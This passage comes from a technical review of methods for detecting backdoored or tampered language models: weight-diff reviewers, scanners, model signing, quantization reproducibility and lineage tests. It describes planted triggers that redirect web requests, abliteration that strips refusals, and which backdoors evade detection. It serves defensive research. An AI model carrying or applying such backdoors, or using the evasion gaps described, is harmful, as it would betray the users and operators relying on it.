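averaged over the writer matrices of the middle layers. Singular values of 3 and 1, for example, give 9/10. Abliterated models, whose makers have removed the internal direction behind refusals, tend to score high. Hurtado then trained refusal back into an abliterated model, which raised its refusal rate from 12% to 100%. The score for this repair was 1.0, the highest possible.

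To tell the two apart, Hurtado also measured how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction, and divided the suspect model's distance by its base model's. This ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 if someone has removed it. Together, the two measurements flagged 53 of 57 public abliterated models and 5 of 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the false-alarm rate was 11%. It might be higher in practice, because none of the 37 harmless models had been trained to refuse more. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a review rather than a rejection.

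This approach requires knowing in advance which behaviour to check. Ma (2024) also began with fixed categories in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, training classifiers to distinguish five harmful types of knowledge edit from one benign type, the factual update. Categories like these can work for toxic content, but whether a new domain name is harmful depends on who ordered it.

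The size of a change alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that fine-tuning always moves the weights, so an examiner has to check whether the suspect model's weights moved further than those of a harmless model trained with the same recipe. A buyer seldom has such a model and would need to train one.

### Checking an update against the order

In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave an advanced language model the weights of small fine-tuned models and let it run its own analysis code. Given a backdoored model and a clean one side by side, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Judging each model alone, it caught only two of the 17 backdoored models, though it raised no false alarms on the 21 clean ones. In many cases it detected that the output had changed, but it reported a backdoor only if it had also identified the trigger.

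Bulut's main study, from November 2026, therefore gave the language model a *brief* to judge the change against. The brief states in a few sentences what the fine-tune was supposed to change.

To make test cases, Bulut fine-tuned the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 about 1,500 times, training each of these *updates* on 600 web-request tasks and a varying number of general coding examples. For the backdoored updates, a third of the web tasks mentioned an invented project, in a sentence such as "This is for the Beech trial," and the example answers to those tasks sent the request to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". (Nobody can register a domain with either ending, so the models couldn't do any damage.) These poisoned examples made up 4%, 11% or 22% of the training data. Bulut counted an update as backdoored only if it used ".invalid" on at least 95% of prompts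 that mentioned the project and almost never on other prompts. Of the 48 updates trained with this backdoor, 47 qualified.

A fixed script summarizes the weight difference on one page, without running any text through either model. The page has two tables of 40 rows each. One lists the tokens that align best with the strongest output directions of the writer matrices, much as the logit lens does. For each row of the other, the script feeds the vector of a single token, such as "test", into the last layer's MLP, once with the base model's weights and once with the update's, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. In one backdoored update, the row for "test" began with "invalid", followed by four variants of it. None of 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut trained for comparison raised "invalid" in that row.

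This backdoor was recognisable from the word "invalid" and its position at the end of a host name, which takes some understanding of code to notice. The size of the effect would not have revealed it. The rise of "invalid" was 9.9 standard deviations above the usual value in the clean fine-tunes, but the top row of a clean fine-tune, measured the same way against the others, scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

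OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the reviewer. It received the page, six ordinary example tasks and the brief. In the standard version of the brief, the update was supposed to improve the code for web requests and change nothing else, especially not the hosts. The reviewer gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the update did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. A probability above 50 counted as a flag.

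GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, or 85%, and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2%. With 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate is below 4.1%.

Bulut then varied the page and the brief to find out what these verdicts depended on:

| Page | Brief | Backdoored updates flagged, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No change of host allowed | 40 |
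| Rows that show the redirect removed | No change of host allowed | 0 |
| Same number of other rows removed | No change of host allowed | 41 |
| Complete | Redirect to ".invalid" allowed | 1 |
| Complete | Redirect to a different ending allowed | 42 |

Bulut deleted the row for the token that ends a host name and every row that listed a form of "invalid", then renumbered the page so that it looked normal. GPT-6 Astra then raised no flags, compared with 41 when Bulut deleted other rows for comparison. It was therefore relying on the host-name and "invalid" rows, not on some general oddity in the rest of the page. The comparison rows were slightly less prominent, but that hardly explains the difference.

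The last two rows of the table show that the reviewer compared the actual destination with the permitted one, rather than treating a redirect as harmless whenever the brief mentioned one.

However, the page can't show the condition that triggers a change. All 47 updates redirect requests only when the project's name appears. When the brief allows ".invalid", Bulut still counts "no flag" as correct because the destination is permitted. But a real order might cover only one of a company's services, and the page could look much the same if an attacker redirected another service's requests to the same destination.

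Bulut also assumes that the brief is correct, which is reasonable for a team that wrote it. But the only description of a model from a public site may come from the uploader, who could be the attacker.

As a control, a further test used clean updates whose training answers contained ".invalid" as often as those of the backdoored updates, but only where the task asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 320 of one kind and 3 of 320 of another. These low numbers are mostly due to the script, since only 2 of 736 such pages listed the word, so it is unclear whether the reviewer could have told an innocent "invalid" from a planted one.

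### A simple script and a cheap comparison

Much of the work in this method happens before the language model sees anything. Bulut wrote a short rule-based script that reads the same page and flags it if a word that the example answers don't contain rises strongly at a host or path token. These are its results beside those of GPT-6 Astra:

| Type of update | Number tested | Flagged by GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by the script |
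|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 47 | 40 | 40 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Extra request to another host | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| One character of the host changed | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless hidden rule | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean | 320 | 7 | 26 |

The main comparison used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of correct verdicts on updates that should be flagged and on updates that shouldn't. GPT-6 Astra reached 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-6 Astra raised fewer false alarms and could read the brief in plain English. The script needs a coded version of the brief and a threshold, and the threshold failed when Bulut moved from the 270-million-weight model to one with a billion weights. On the larger model, the script flagged 17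 of 27 clean updates, while GPT-6 Astra flagged none and found all nine backdoors.

The harmless rules, such as renaming a variable under a trigger, bear most directly on the question of harm. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 16, which is encouraging. But its first finding concerned a harmless rule in only four of those reviews, so in most of the others it may have missed the rule rather than classified it as harmless.

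The page works best for the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it for, in which one whole token replaces another. GPT-6 Astra never found a one-character change. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful rule, one of which disabled an error check, and GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of the 16 updates that contained them. For the main backdoor, it found 15 of 16 when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, but only 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut did not test lower rates or an attacker who knew about the method.

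Running the models worked better than reading their weights. In an alternative that takes little compute, the base model and the update each process the six example tasks together with their correct answers. A script then lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely, which resembles Diff Mining on a very small scale. Although no trigger appears in these tasks, "invalid" became more likely where a host name was about to end. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, up from 40, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

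GPT-6 Astra found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weights and 41 from the outputs. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP matched the base model's and one of the page's two tables was empty. A different page might work better, but the supplier chooses which matrices to train.

### If one update in a thousand has a backdoor

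A false-alarm rate of 2.2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one update in 1,000 contains one. Among 100,000 updates, 100 are then backdoored, and at Bulut's rates the reviewer flags 85 of them. It also flags about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flagged updates that really contain a backdoor is

85 / (85 + 2,185) ≈ 0.037

or about 4%. If the true false-alarm rate is at the upper limit of 4.1%, the share falls to 2%.

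A flag still raises the probability of a backdoor about 37-fold, and an update that passes has only about a one in 6,500 chance of being backdoored. But a company that treated every flag as proof of tampering would wrongly accuse its suppliers about 26 times for each correct accusation. Flags are more reliable when there is already reason for suspicion. If one update in ten were backdoored, perhaps because attackers had broken into the supplier's systems, about 81% of the flags would be correct.

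The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real rate. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or one in about 650,000. The malicious content was in the model files and chat templates, not in the weights, and a scan counts only what it can detect, so the result is weak evidence of how common backdoors are. If backdoors were that rare, testing every repository with a false-alarm rate of 2.2% would produce roughly 72,000 false alarms and about four real finds.

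If one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,200 for half of the flags to be correct. Showing that a method achieves this rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 clean updates without a false alarm. Bulut's set of 320 is already large for this field.

Asking the same reviewer again would not help much. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. Five of the seven false alarms on clean updates also recurred under a different brief. The false alarms seem to come from the pages themselves, where an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" happens to rise at part of a path or host name.

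A check based on different evidence is more likely to remove such errors. With the output comparison, GPT-6 Astra flagged one of 160 clean updates. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, both would flag about 83 backdoored updates and 14 clean ones out of the original 100,000, so most of those flags would be right. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on a single false alarm and on the errors being unrelated, which Bulut did not test.

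### When the examiner also has the training data

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have more evidence than a buyer does, because they hold the training data and the model from both before and after fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all of this to an AI agent, which could read the training examples, query both models and assign a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research, chosen so that each training example looked harmless by itself, and on five benign fine-tunes.

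At a threshold that kept false alarms to 1%, the agent detected the attacks in 56.2% of its audits. The team audited each model 20 times but had only five benign models, so the 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits. If one fine-tune in 1,000 were an attack and these rates held, about 5% of flags would be correct.

Some of the high scores for benign models were arguably justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Another was trained to write insecure code for teaching, and Egler and colleagues concede that someone could use it to get working exploits. One of the eight attacks also consisted of training on insecure code. In cases like these, the agent may identify the change correctly and still give a score that conflicts with the label, because the label depends on what the customer wants the model for.

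### A scanner that cleared no model

The scanner in Tanveer (2026), *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, can work without a trusted copy or a brief. It inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary chat contexts as possible triggers and checks whether the model responds with a request for action, such as starting a program or downloading a file. If it finds serious cases of this, it labels the model "backdoored". If it finds only weaker signs, such as unusual activations, it labels the model "suspicious", and if it finds neither, "clean".

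Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models, five of them altered. It labelled four of the altered models backdoored and the fifth suspicious. For one of them, it recovered a special token after which the model produced a request to open Notepad, which gives an examiner something concrete to check. But it also labelled all 17 unaltered models suspicious rather than clean. Rare tokens can produce activations unlike those of ordinary text even in an unaltered model.

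Of the 18 models labelled suspicious, 17 were harmless. A company that accepted only clean models would have had none to use. The stronger verdict looks more useful, since none of the 17 unaltered models received it. But with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%, and Tanveer had refined the decision rule on the same models. The scanner also doesn't check whether the owner's task permits the action, so an assistant that is supposed to open programs could produce the same evidence as an altered one.

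When a trusted copy is available, Tanveer can also look for rows of a weight matrix that changed far more than the others. In a small test on Llama 3.2, this method flagged both a model with a trained backdoor and a harmless fine-tune. Their most extreme rows lay 14.64 and 14.08 standard deviations above the average, respectively.

### Honest processing of a model

The third premise of the argument from photographs was that an examiner can tell a disturbance from honest processing. The type of operation can help with photographs, since retouching such as brightening leaves the sensor pattern in place. It does not help with fine-tuning, which suppliers use to carry out orders and attackers use to plant backdoors. Ignoring all fine-tuning would therefore miss the backdoors, while treating all of it as suspicious would flag every adapted model.

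The premise fails when the examiner has only the weights. It holds in a weaker form when the examiner can describe the change and compare that description with a reliable statement of what the owner ordered. Bulut's results support the weaker form for one kind of redirect in full fine-tunes of a small model, where permission in the brief reduced the flags from 40 to 1. The results don't yet extend to adapters, or to changes that the page was not built to show.

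Other harmless changes have been studied less. In Hurtado's test, two of the nine merged models set off false alarms. Neither Hurtado's harmless models nor Bulut's updates included quantized models, so it isn't known how often the rounding in quantization would by itself set off a false alarm with either method.

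## Provenance: signed files and tests of descent

Some things that an examiner can't learn from a model's weights are on record elsewhere, such as who released the file and what it contained at the time. People call this kind of evidence provenance, but they use the word for three different claims:

1. The file is unchanged since a named party signed it.
2. The model descends from a particular other model.
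3. The model behaves as its maker says.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, makes a similar division in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Some of these claims can be true of a model when others are false. PoisonGPT descended from GPT-J-6B, and its users could have received the file exactly as its makers uploaded it, but a claim that it answered questions as GPT-J-6B did would have been false.

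A maker can sign a statement about behaviour, such as a benchmark score, together with the file. The signature proves who reported the score but is no evidence that the score is right. If the score turns out to be wrong, users can trust that maker less in future. Cryptography can establish the first claim and statistics can support the second, but the third always needs testing.

### Digests and hash trees

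SHA-256, a widely used digest function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. Anyone who downloads a model can therefore check the file by comparing its digest with the one the maker published.

If the maker records a separate digest for each *tensor* (a matrix or other array of weights stored under its own name), the digests that don't match show which tensors changed. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, organises these digests so that an examiner needs only a few of them. The maker joins neighbouring digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats until one digest, the root, remains.

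Suppose that a model has eight tensors and someone has altered one. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Tensors covered | Maker's digest | Suspect's digest | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 (root) | 7c1e | b902 | No |
| 1–4 | 3fa8 | 3fa8 | Yes |
| 5–8 | e511 | 0d76 | No |
| 5–6 | 92bd | 5a40 | No |
| 7–8 | c6e7 | c6e7 | Yes |
| 5 | 18f3 | 18f3 | Yes |
| 6 | a04b | 77d9 | No |

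The roots differ, so the examiner compares the trees half by half. The first halves match, so tensors 1 to 4 are unchanged. The examiner then follows the mismatches down the second half to tensor 6.

This took seven comparisons, only one fewer than checking the eight tensors one by one, but with 1,024 tensors it would take 21. The examiner's computer still has to read every weight in the suspect file once to compute its digests, but the maker has to supply only digests, not the original weights. Without the original weights to subtract, the examiner learns where the change is but not what it does.

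A plain list would do for most models, since 300 digests take up less than 10 kilobytes. A tree is more useful when the pieces are small. A model with eight billion weights contains almost two million blocks of 4,096 weights. Their digests take up about 62 megabytes, and a tree would find one altered block with at most 43 comparisons. Smaller pieces don't always give a better answer, because a ROME edit would change nearly every digest in one matrix. As with a fragile watermark, the examiner would not see the single direction behind the edit.

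*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind on a full-size Qwen model. The maker signs a list of digests, one for each weight file. Before loading the model, a program recomputes the digests and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or modified. The unmodified model passed. After the researchers installed an attack that changed six tensors, the program rejected the model and flagged exactly those six. File digests could only have shown which files had changed, so the program must also have compared individual tensors.

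They warn against checking only the part of a model that seems most exposed. The model has a large lookup table that supplies stored values during a calculation. Their attack changed the weights that process the table's output and left the table itself unchanged.

### How developers sign models

Someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the digest beside it too. A digital signature prevents this because only the maker has the private key needed to produce one.

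The usual practice is to sign a *manifest*, a list of all the model's files with their digests. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, describes a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which puts one signature on the whole manifest and stores that signature in a separate file (OpenSSF, 2025). Signing leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a fragile watermark has to change them. The manifest also covers the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Covering these files matters because the malicious models found in the scan of Hugging Face had their harmful content outside the weights.

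CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, a site where people share models. Makers can sign with ordinary long-lived keys, but anyone who steals one can use it to sign malicious files. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues certificates that expire quickly and are tied to the signer's account.

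Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a tool that verifies a model after the user enters the identity that should have signed it. This step could have exposed PoisonGPT. Its makers could have validly signed the file as "EleuterAI", and the check would have failed only if the user entered the correct spelling, "EleutherAI".

### Signed edit histories for pictures

The counterpart for photographs is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed manifest to the picture, containing a digest of the image data and a list of actions, such as cropping or adding generated content. A program that later edits the picture adds its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one, so together they form an edit history.

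Such a history can help where localizers fail. If a generative model redraws every pixel, the history can still show that someone used a generative tool and which earlier picture they used it on. But each program has to record its edits, and many websites remove this information when users upload a picture, so a missing history is weak evidence of forgery. Even a complete history is only as reliable as the parties who signed it.

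Model signing is less developed in this respect. CoSAI describes a second stage in which anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a signed model signs the result and links that signature to the parent model's. In 2025 the OMS tools mainly supported the first stage, which is signing the files of one finished model. Signed records of how a model was made were planned for later. CoSAI mentions C2PA's manifest as one possible format for a model's digests, but prefers OMS because it is simpler.

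### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature covers whatever is in the file when it is signed. NVIDIA says it signs models just before publication, so a model altered between training and publication would still receive a valid signature. CoSAI therefore advises signing once at the end of training and again at publication, which would expose an insider who altered the model in between.

A signature would not expose a backdoor that was already there when training ended. A supplier can sign an update that redirects a customer's web requests to another host, as in Bulut's test cases, as easily as an honest update. Fogel and colleagues report the same limitation for their check, which also doesn't protect against a stolen signing key or changes made in memory after the check finishes. This is why CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it.

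Customers who use a model over the internet have no file to check. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes that providers sign each answer to tie it to a particular version of the model. Sharif writes that no production system does this yet.

### When the signed weights are not the weights that run

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized version made by someone other than the developer. Quantization changes the stored numbers, so the file's digests no longer match the developer's, even if the person who quantized it was honest. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature then covers weights the user never runs.

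The person who quantized the model can sign the new file, but the signature proves only who made it. Someone who adds a backdoor during quantization can sign the result too. To link the file to the signed original, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, bit for bit. Software developers already do this with programs. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt.

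Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no weights. Publishers had not recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion for any of the remaining 198. The original weights and any calibration data were in principle available for 148, but all 198 lacked a record of the computer environment, for which GGUF has no field.

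Other people can still reproduce some of these files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight, a four-bit and an eight-bit file from each of four repositories. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor.

One setting was the list of tensors that the publisher had kept at higher precision, which the label "Q4_K_M" on a four-bit file doesn't fully specify. The other was how many times the processor rounds when it computes a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, and others round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.05 × 1.05 − 1.10 gives 0 if the processor rounds 1.1025 to 1.10 first, and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Quantization involves choosing a scale for each block of weights, and such tiny differences can change which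 scale is chosen when two are almost equally good.

Forcing the processor to round both times made four-bit files identical on the two kinds of computer tested, with no measurable loss of quality. Liu and Tsai recommend making this the default. The publisher would also have to release the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same text, its values differed only slightly from the published ones, but using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

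A verifier can save work by repeating the conversion for only a random sample of blocks and checking those against a signed hash tree, but a small sample will probably miss a small change. If ten blocks in a file of a million have been altered, checking 10,000 blocks gives about a 10% chance of hitting at least one of them. A 95% chance requires checking roughly 26% of the file.

Even a perfect match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during quantization. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized, and quantizing such a model without tampering would still produce the bad behaviour.

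### Why descent needs a test

A conversion that changes every digest can still leave a model's ancestry easy to recognise. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a four-bit version of Mistral 7B with its parent by sampling weights at the same positions in both. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

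Such tests are useful because the records are poor. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and nobody checks the parents that uploaders do name. The tests also often lead to accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistic of the attention weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same statistic in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs of models score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

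Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore prints the scores of unrelated models beside every result, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. In a test on 15 public models with well-documented parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among its candidates, and made no false matches.

It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If a model is 70% one parent and 30% another, a weight of 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second becomes 0.13 in the merged model. Half a million sampled weights provide more than enough such equations to work out the proportions. For one merged model with published proportions, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

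### Exact probabilities from shuffled copies

A similarity score is stronger evidence when we know how likely it was to arise by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate this probability. They call two models independent if their training started from separately chosen random weights, even if both learned from the same data.

Their method relies on the arbitrary order of a model's neurons. The random starting weights don't favour any order, and ordinary training treats all neurons alike, so a copy of model A with its neurons reordered is exactly as likely an outcome of A's training as A itself. The examiner can therefore make as many equivalent copies as they want without retraining.

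The examiner measures how similar A is to B, then repeats the measurement with 99 copies of A whose neurons have been reordered. If the models are independent, the original A is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the similarity ranking, so coming first gives a p-value of 0.01. If B descends from A, their neurons are still in matching positions, and the original is much more similar to B than the copies are.

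Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching each neuron in A with a similar one in B and checking how closely the matches follow the original order. If two unrelated models had ten neurons each, the matches would be in exactly the original order once in 3,628,800 cases. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so even rough agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance. Results from different layers can also be combined.

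Researchers tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B design for shared descent. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, with several p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

The team also trained two models on the same data with different random starts and compared them at four stages using four tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many.

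The exact p-values don't require trust in B's maker, but they protect only against false matches. If B is a derived model, someone can make it look independent by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many recent models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, whose results the model multiplies together. Anyone who moves a neuron has to move both sets. The examiner feeds the same text to both models and matches their neurons twice, once using each set, then checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings should agree even when the neurons have been reordered; otherwise they should agree only by chance. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were distributed almost as exact p-values would be.

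The second test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This locates what two models have in common rather than what someone changed.

### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

If the examiner can see only the suspect model's answers, they can check how often it agrees with its supposed parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent short random prompts to both models and counted how often the two gave the same next token. They avoided prompts such as "To be or not to" because almost any model would continue with "be".

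To decide how much agreement is suspicious, they also measured the suspect's agreement with a set of unrelated models. The supposed parent has to agree with the suspect significantly more often than any of the unrelated models does, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Suppose the suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 40%. With 100 prompts, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is nearly eight standard errors.

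Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents (recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 0.56 to 0.77 and lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.92. Precision probably fell because, with more prompts, the test can also detect slight similarities between models that merely learned from similar data.

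The choice of unrelated models matters even more. With only four picked at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. Two independent medical models can easily match each other more closely than either matches a general chatbot.

Zhu and colleagues give another reason for caution. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models trained independently.

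### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A developer who has a record of the training data's order can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and check whether it tends to be higher for later examples.

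Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, so an independent model can reflect a particular shuffle only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts. Testing for traces of the shuffle therefore avoids the main weakness of comparing answers.

The correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many examples. If the true correlation is 0.01, the result would typically be one standard error above zero with 10,000 examples and ten standard errors above zero with a million.

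The team tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting the original training text, so hiding a model's descent this way would have lowered the model's quality.

According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The main obstacle to wider use of the test is that few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

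### Which model came first

A lineage test can show that two models are related without showing which is the parent. This matters if someone presents an altered model as the original. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family to identify the parent.

The method relies on the fact that separate fine-tunes usually move a model's weights in almost perpendicular directions. Suppose a model had just two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes at (3, 0) and (0, 4). At the parent, the directions to the two fine-tunes are 90 degrees apart. At the first fine-tune, the directions to the other two models are only 53 degrees apart, because the direction to its sibling points partly back towards the parent. When two related models are compared using a third, the one with the wider angle is more likely to have come first.

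None of the weight-based tests detects *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model can behave much like the old one without inheriting any of its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) treat not detecting distillation as an advantage. Their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and independent models, so it measures ancestry rather than similar behaviour.

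### Robust and fragile evidence

Researchers design lineage tests to survive fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. A backdoor or a rewritten fact is usually a smaller change than any of these, so it survives too. The two kinds of evidence would typically give these results for a suspect model:

| What happened to the model | Digest | Lineage test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Matches | Related |
| An honest user quantized it | Doesn't match | Related |
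| An attacker added a backdoor | Doesn't match | Related |
| Someone substituted an unrelated model | Doesn't match | Unrelated |

The second and third rows are identical. A digest check fails after any change, harmless or not, and a lineage test passes after almost any change.

Adjusting the threshold of a lineage test would not separate edited models from honestly quantized ones. If an edit changes a model's weights by 1% of their overall size, in a direction unrelated to the weights, the cosine similarity to the original would be about 0.99995. Honest quantization lowered it to 0.998 in Bin Adil and Aamir's example, a drop 40 times as large. A threshold strict enough to catch the edit would therefore also reject every four-bit copy. Some tests would miss certain edits entirely. One of Zhu and colleagues' tests uses only weights on the input side of each MLP, so it would not detect a ROME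 edit, which changes the matrix on the output side.

Researchers studying lineage tests usually assume that the attacker wants to hide where a model came from, for instance to avoid the terms of a licence. But someone distributing a backdoored version of a popular model wants users to recognise its parent, so a correct positive result would help them.

Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai propose, is one way to tell the second row from the third, because it tests whether the file changed in the announced way, not just whether it changed. It is practical for quantization, which takes little computing power. To verify a fine-tune this way, an examiner would need the training data and settings and would have to reproduce the same rounding through thousands of training steps.

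The two kinds of evidence are more useful in sequence. A lineage test can find the likely parent of an unidentified model, such as those in the Jane Street puzzle, and a signed digest can confirm that the downloaded copy of that parent is the one its developer released. The examiner can then safely subtract the parent's weights from the unidentified model's.

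## Searching for a backdoor without a trusted copy

Sometimes no trusted original is available, either because the suspect model's parent was never published or because the developer who trained the model planted the backdoor. When a photograph has no available original, an examiner compares its regions with each other and looks for one that lacks the pattern the others share.

Without a trusted copy, an examiner can compare parts of the model with each other. These can be the neurons in one layer or the matrices of different layers, which Youssef and colleagues compared to find the matrix that ROME had edited. The examiner can also ignore the weights and compare the model's responses to different inputs, hoping that a trigger has an effect no ordinary input has. Most published methods compare responses.

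### Comparing neurons within a layer

Zeng and colleagues tried the first comparison on models they had altered with Lazarus. For every neuron in the last MLP, they measured the lengths of its two sets of input weights and its output vector, then calculated in two ways how unusual these lengths were for the layer. Each model's score was the score of its most unusual neuron.

They then added three checks based on how Lazarus works. One of these, for example, tests whether the longest output vector in the layer points towards a single token. A logistic regression trained on 151 models combined the measures, and they tested it on 66 others:

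| Measures used | Edited models flagged, of 35 | Unedited models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons of neuron size | 32 | 10 |
| Three checks based on Lazarus | 28 | 3 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

The two size comparisons, which come closest to comparing parts of a photograph with each other, flagged almost a third of the untouched models. Every pixel of a photograph passes through the same camera, but neurons serve different functions, and some are very large even in an untouched model. A layer also has so many neurons that some will be unusually large by chance. If their sizes followed a normal distribution, the largest of 12,000 would typically be almost four standard deviations above the average.

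The other three checks removed most of the false alarms, but they are specific to one attack. The edited test models were also made with the same method and from the same three base models as those in the training set. With three false alarms in 31, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%.

### Searching for the trigger

The classic way to compare a model's responses is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) assumes that a small, fixed pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, makes an image classifier give one particular label. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes pictures of other things receive that label. Normally this pattern has to be large. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern is probably a trigger. The other labels serve as the standard of comparison in place of a trusted copy.

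This works for a classifier with ten labels, but a language model's planted answer could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible answers of seven tokens. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, explains why searching for the trigger would be hard even if the examiner knew the answer. In an image, the search can change pixels in small steps and follow whichever direction helps, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the answer in the right order.

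Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the answer together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model so that "Thunder rolls across the sky" triggered a statement defending animal cruelty. All four search methods they tried ended with an error of around 4.5, while the real trigger and answer had an error of 0.1.

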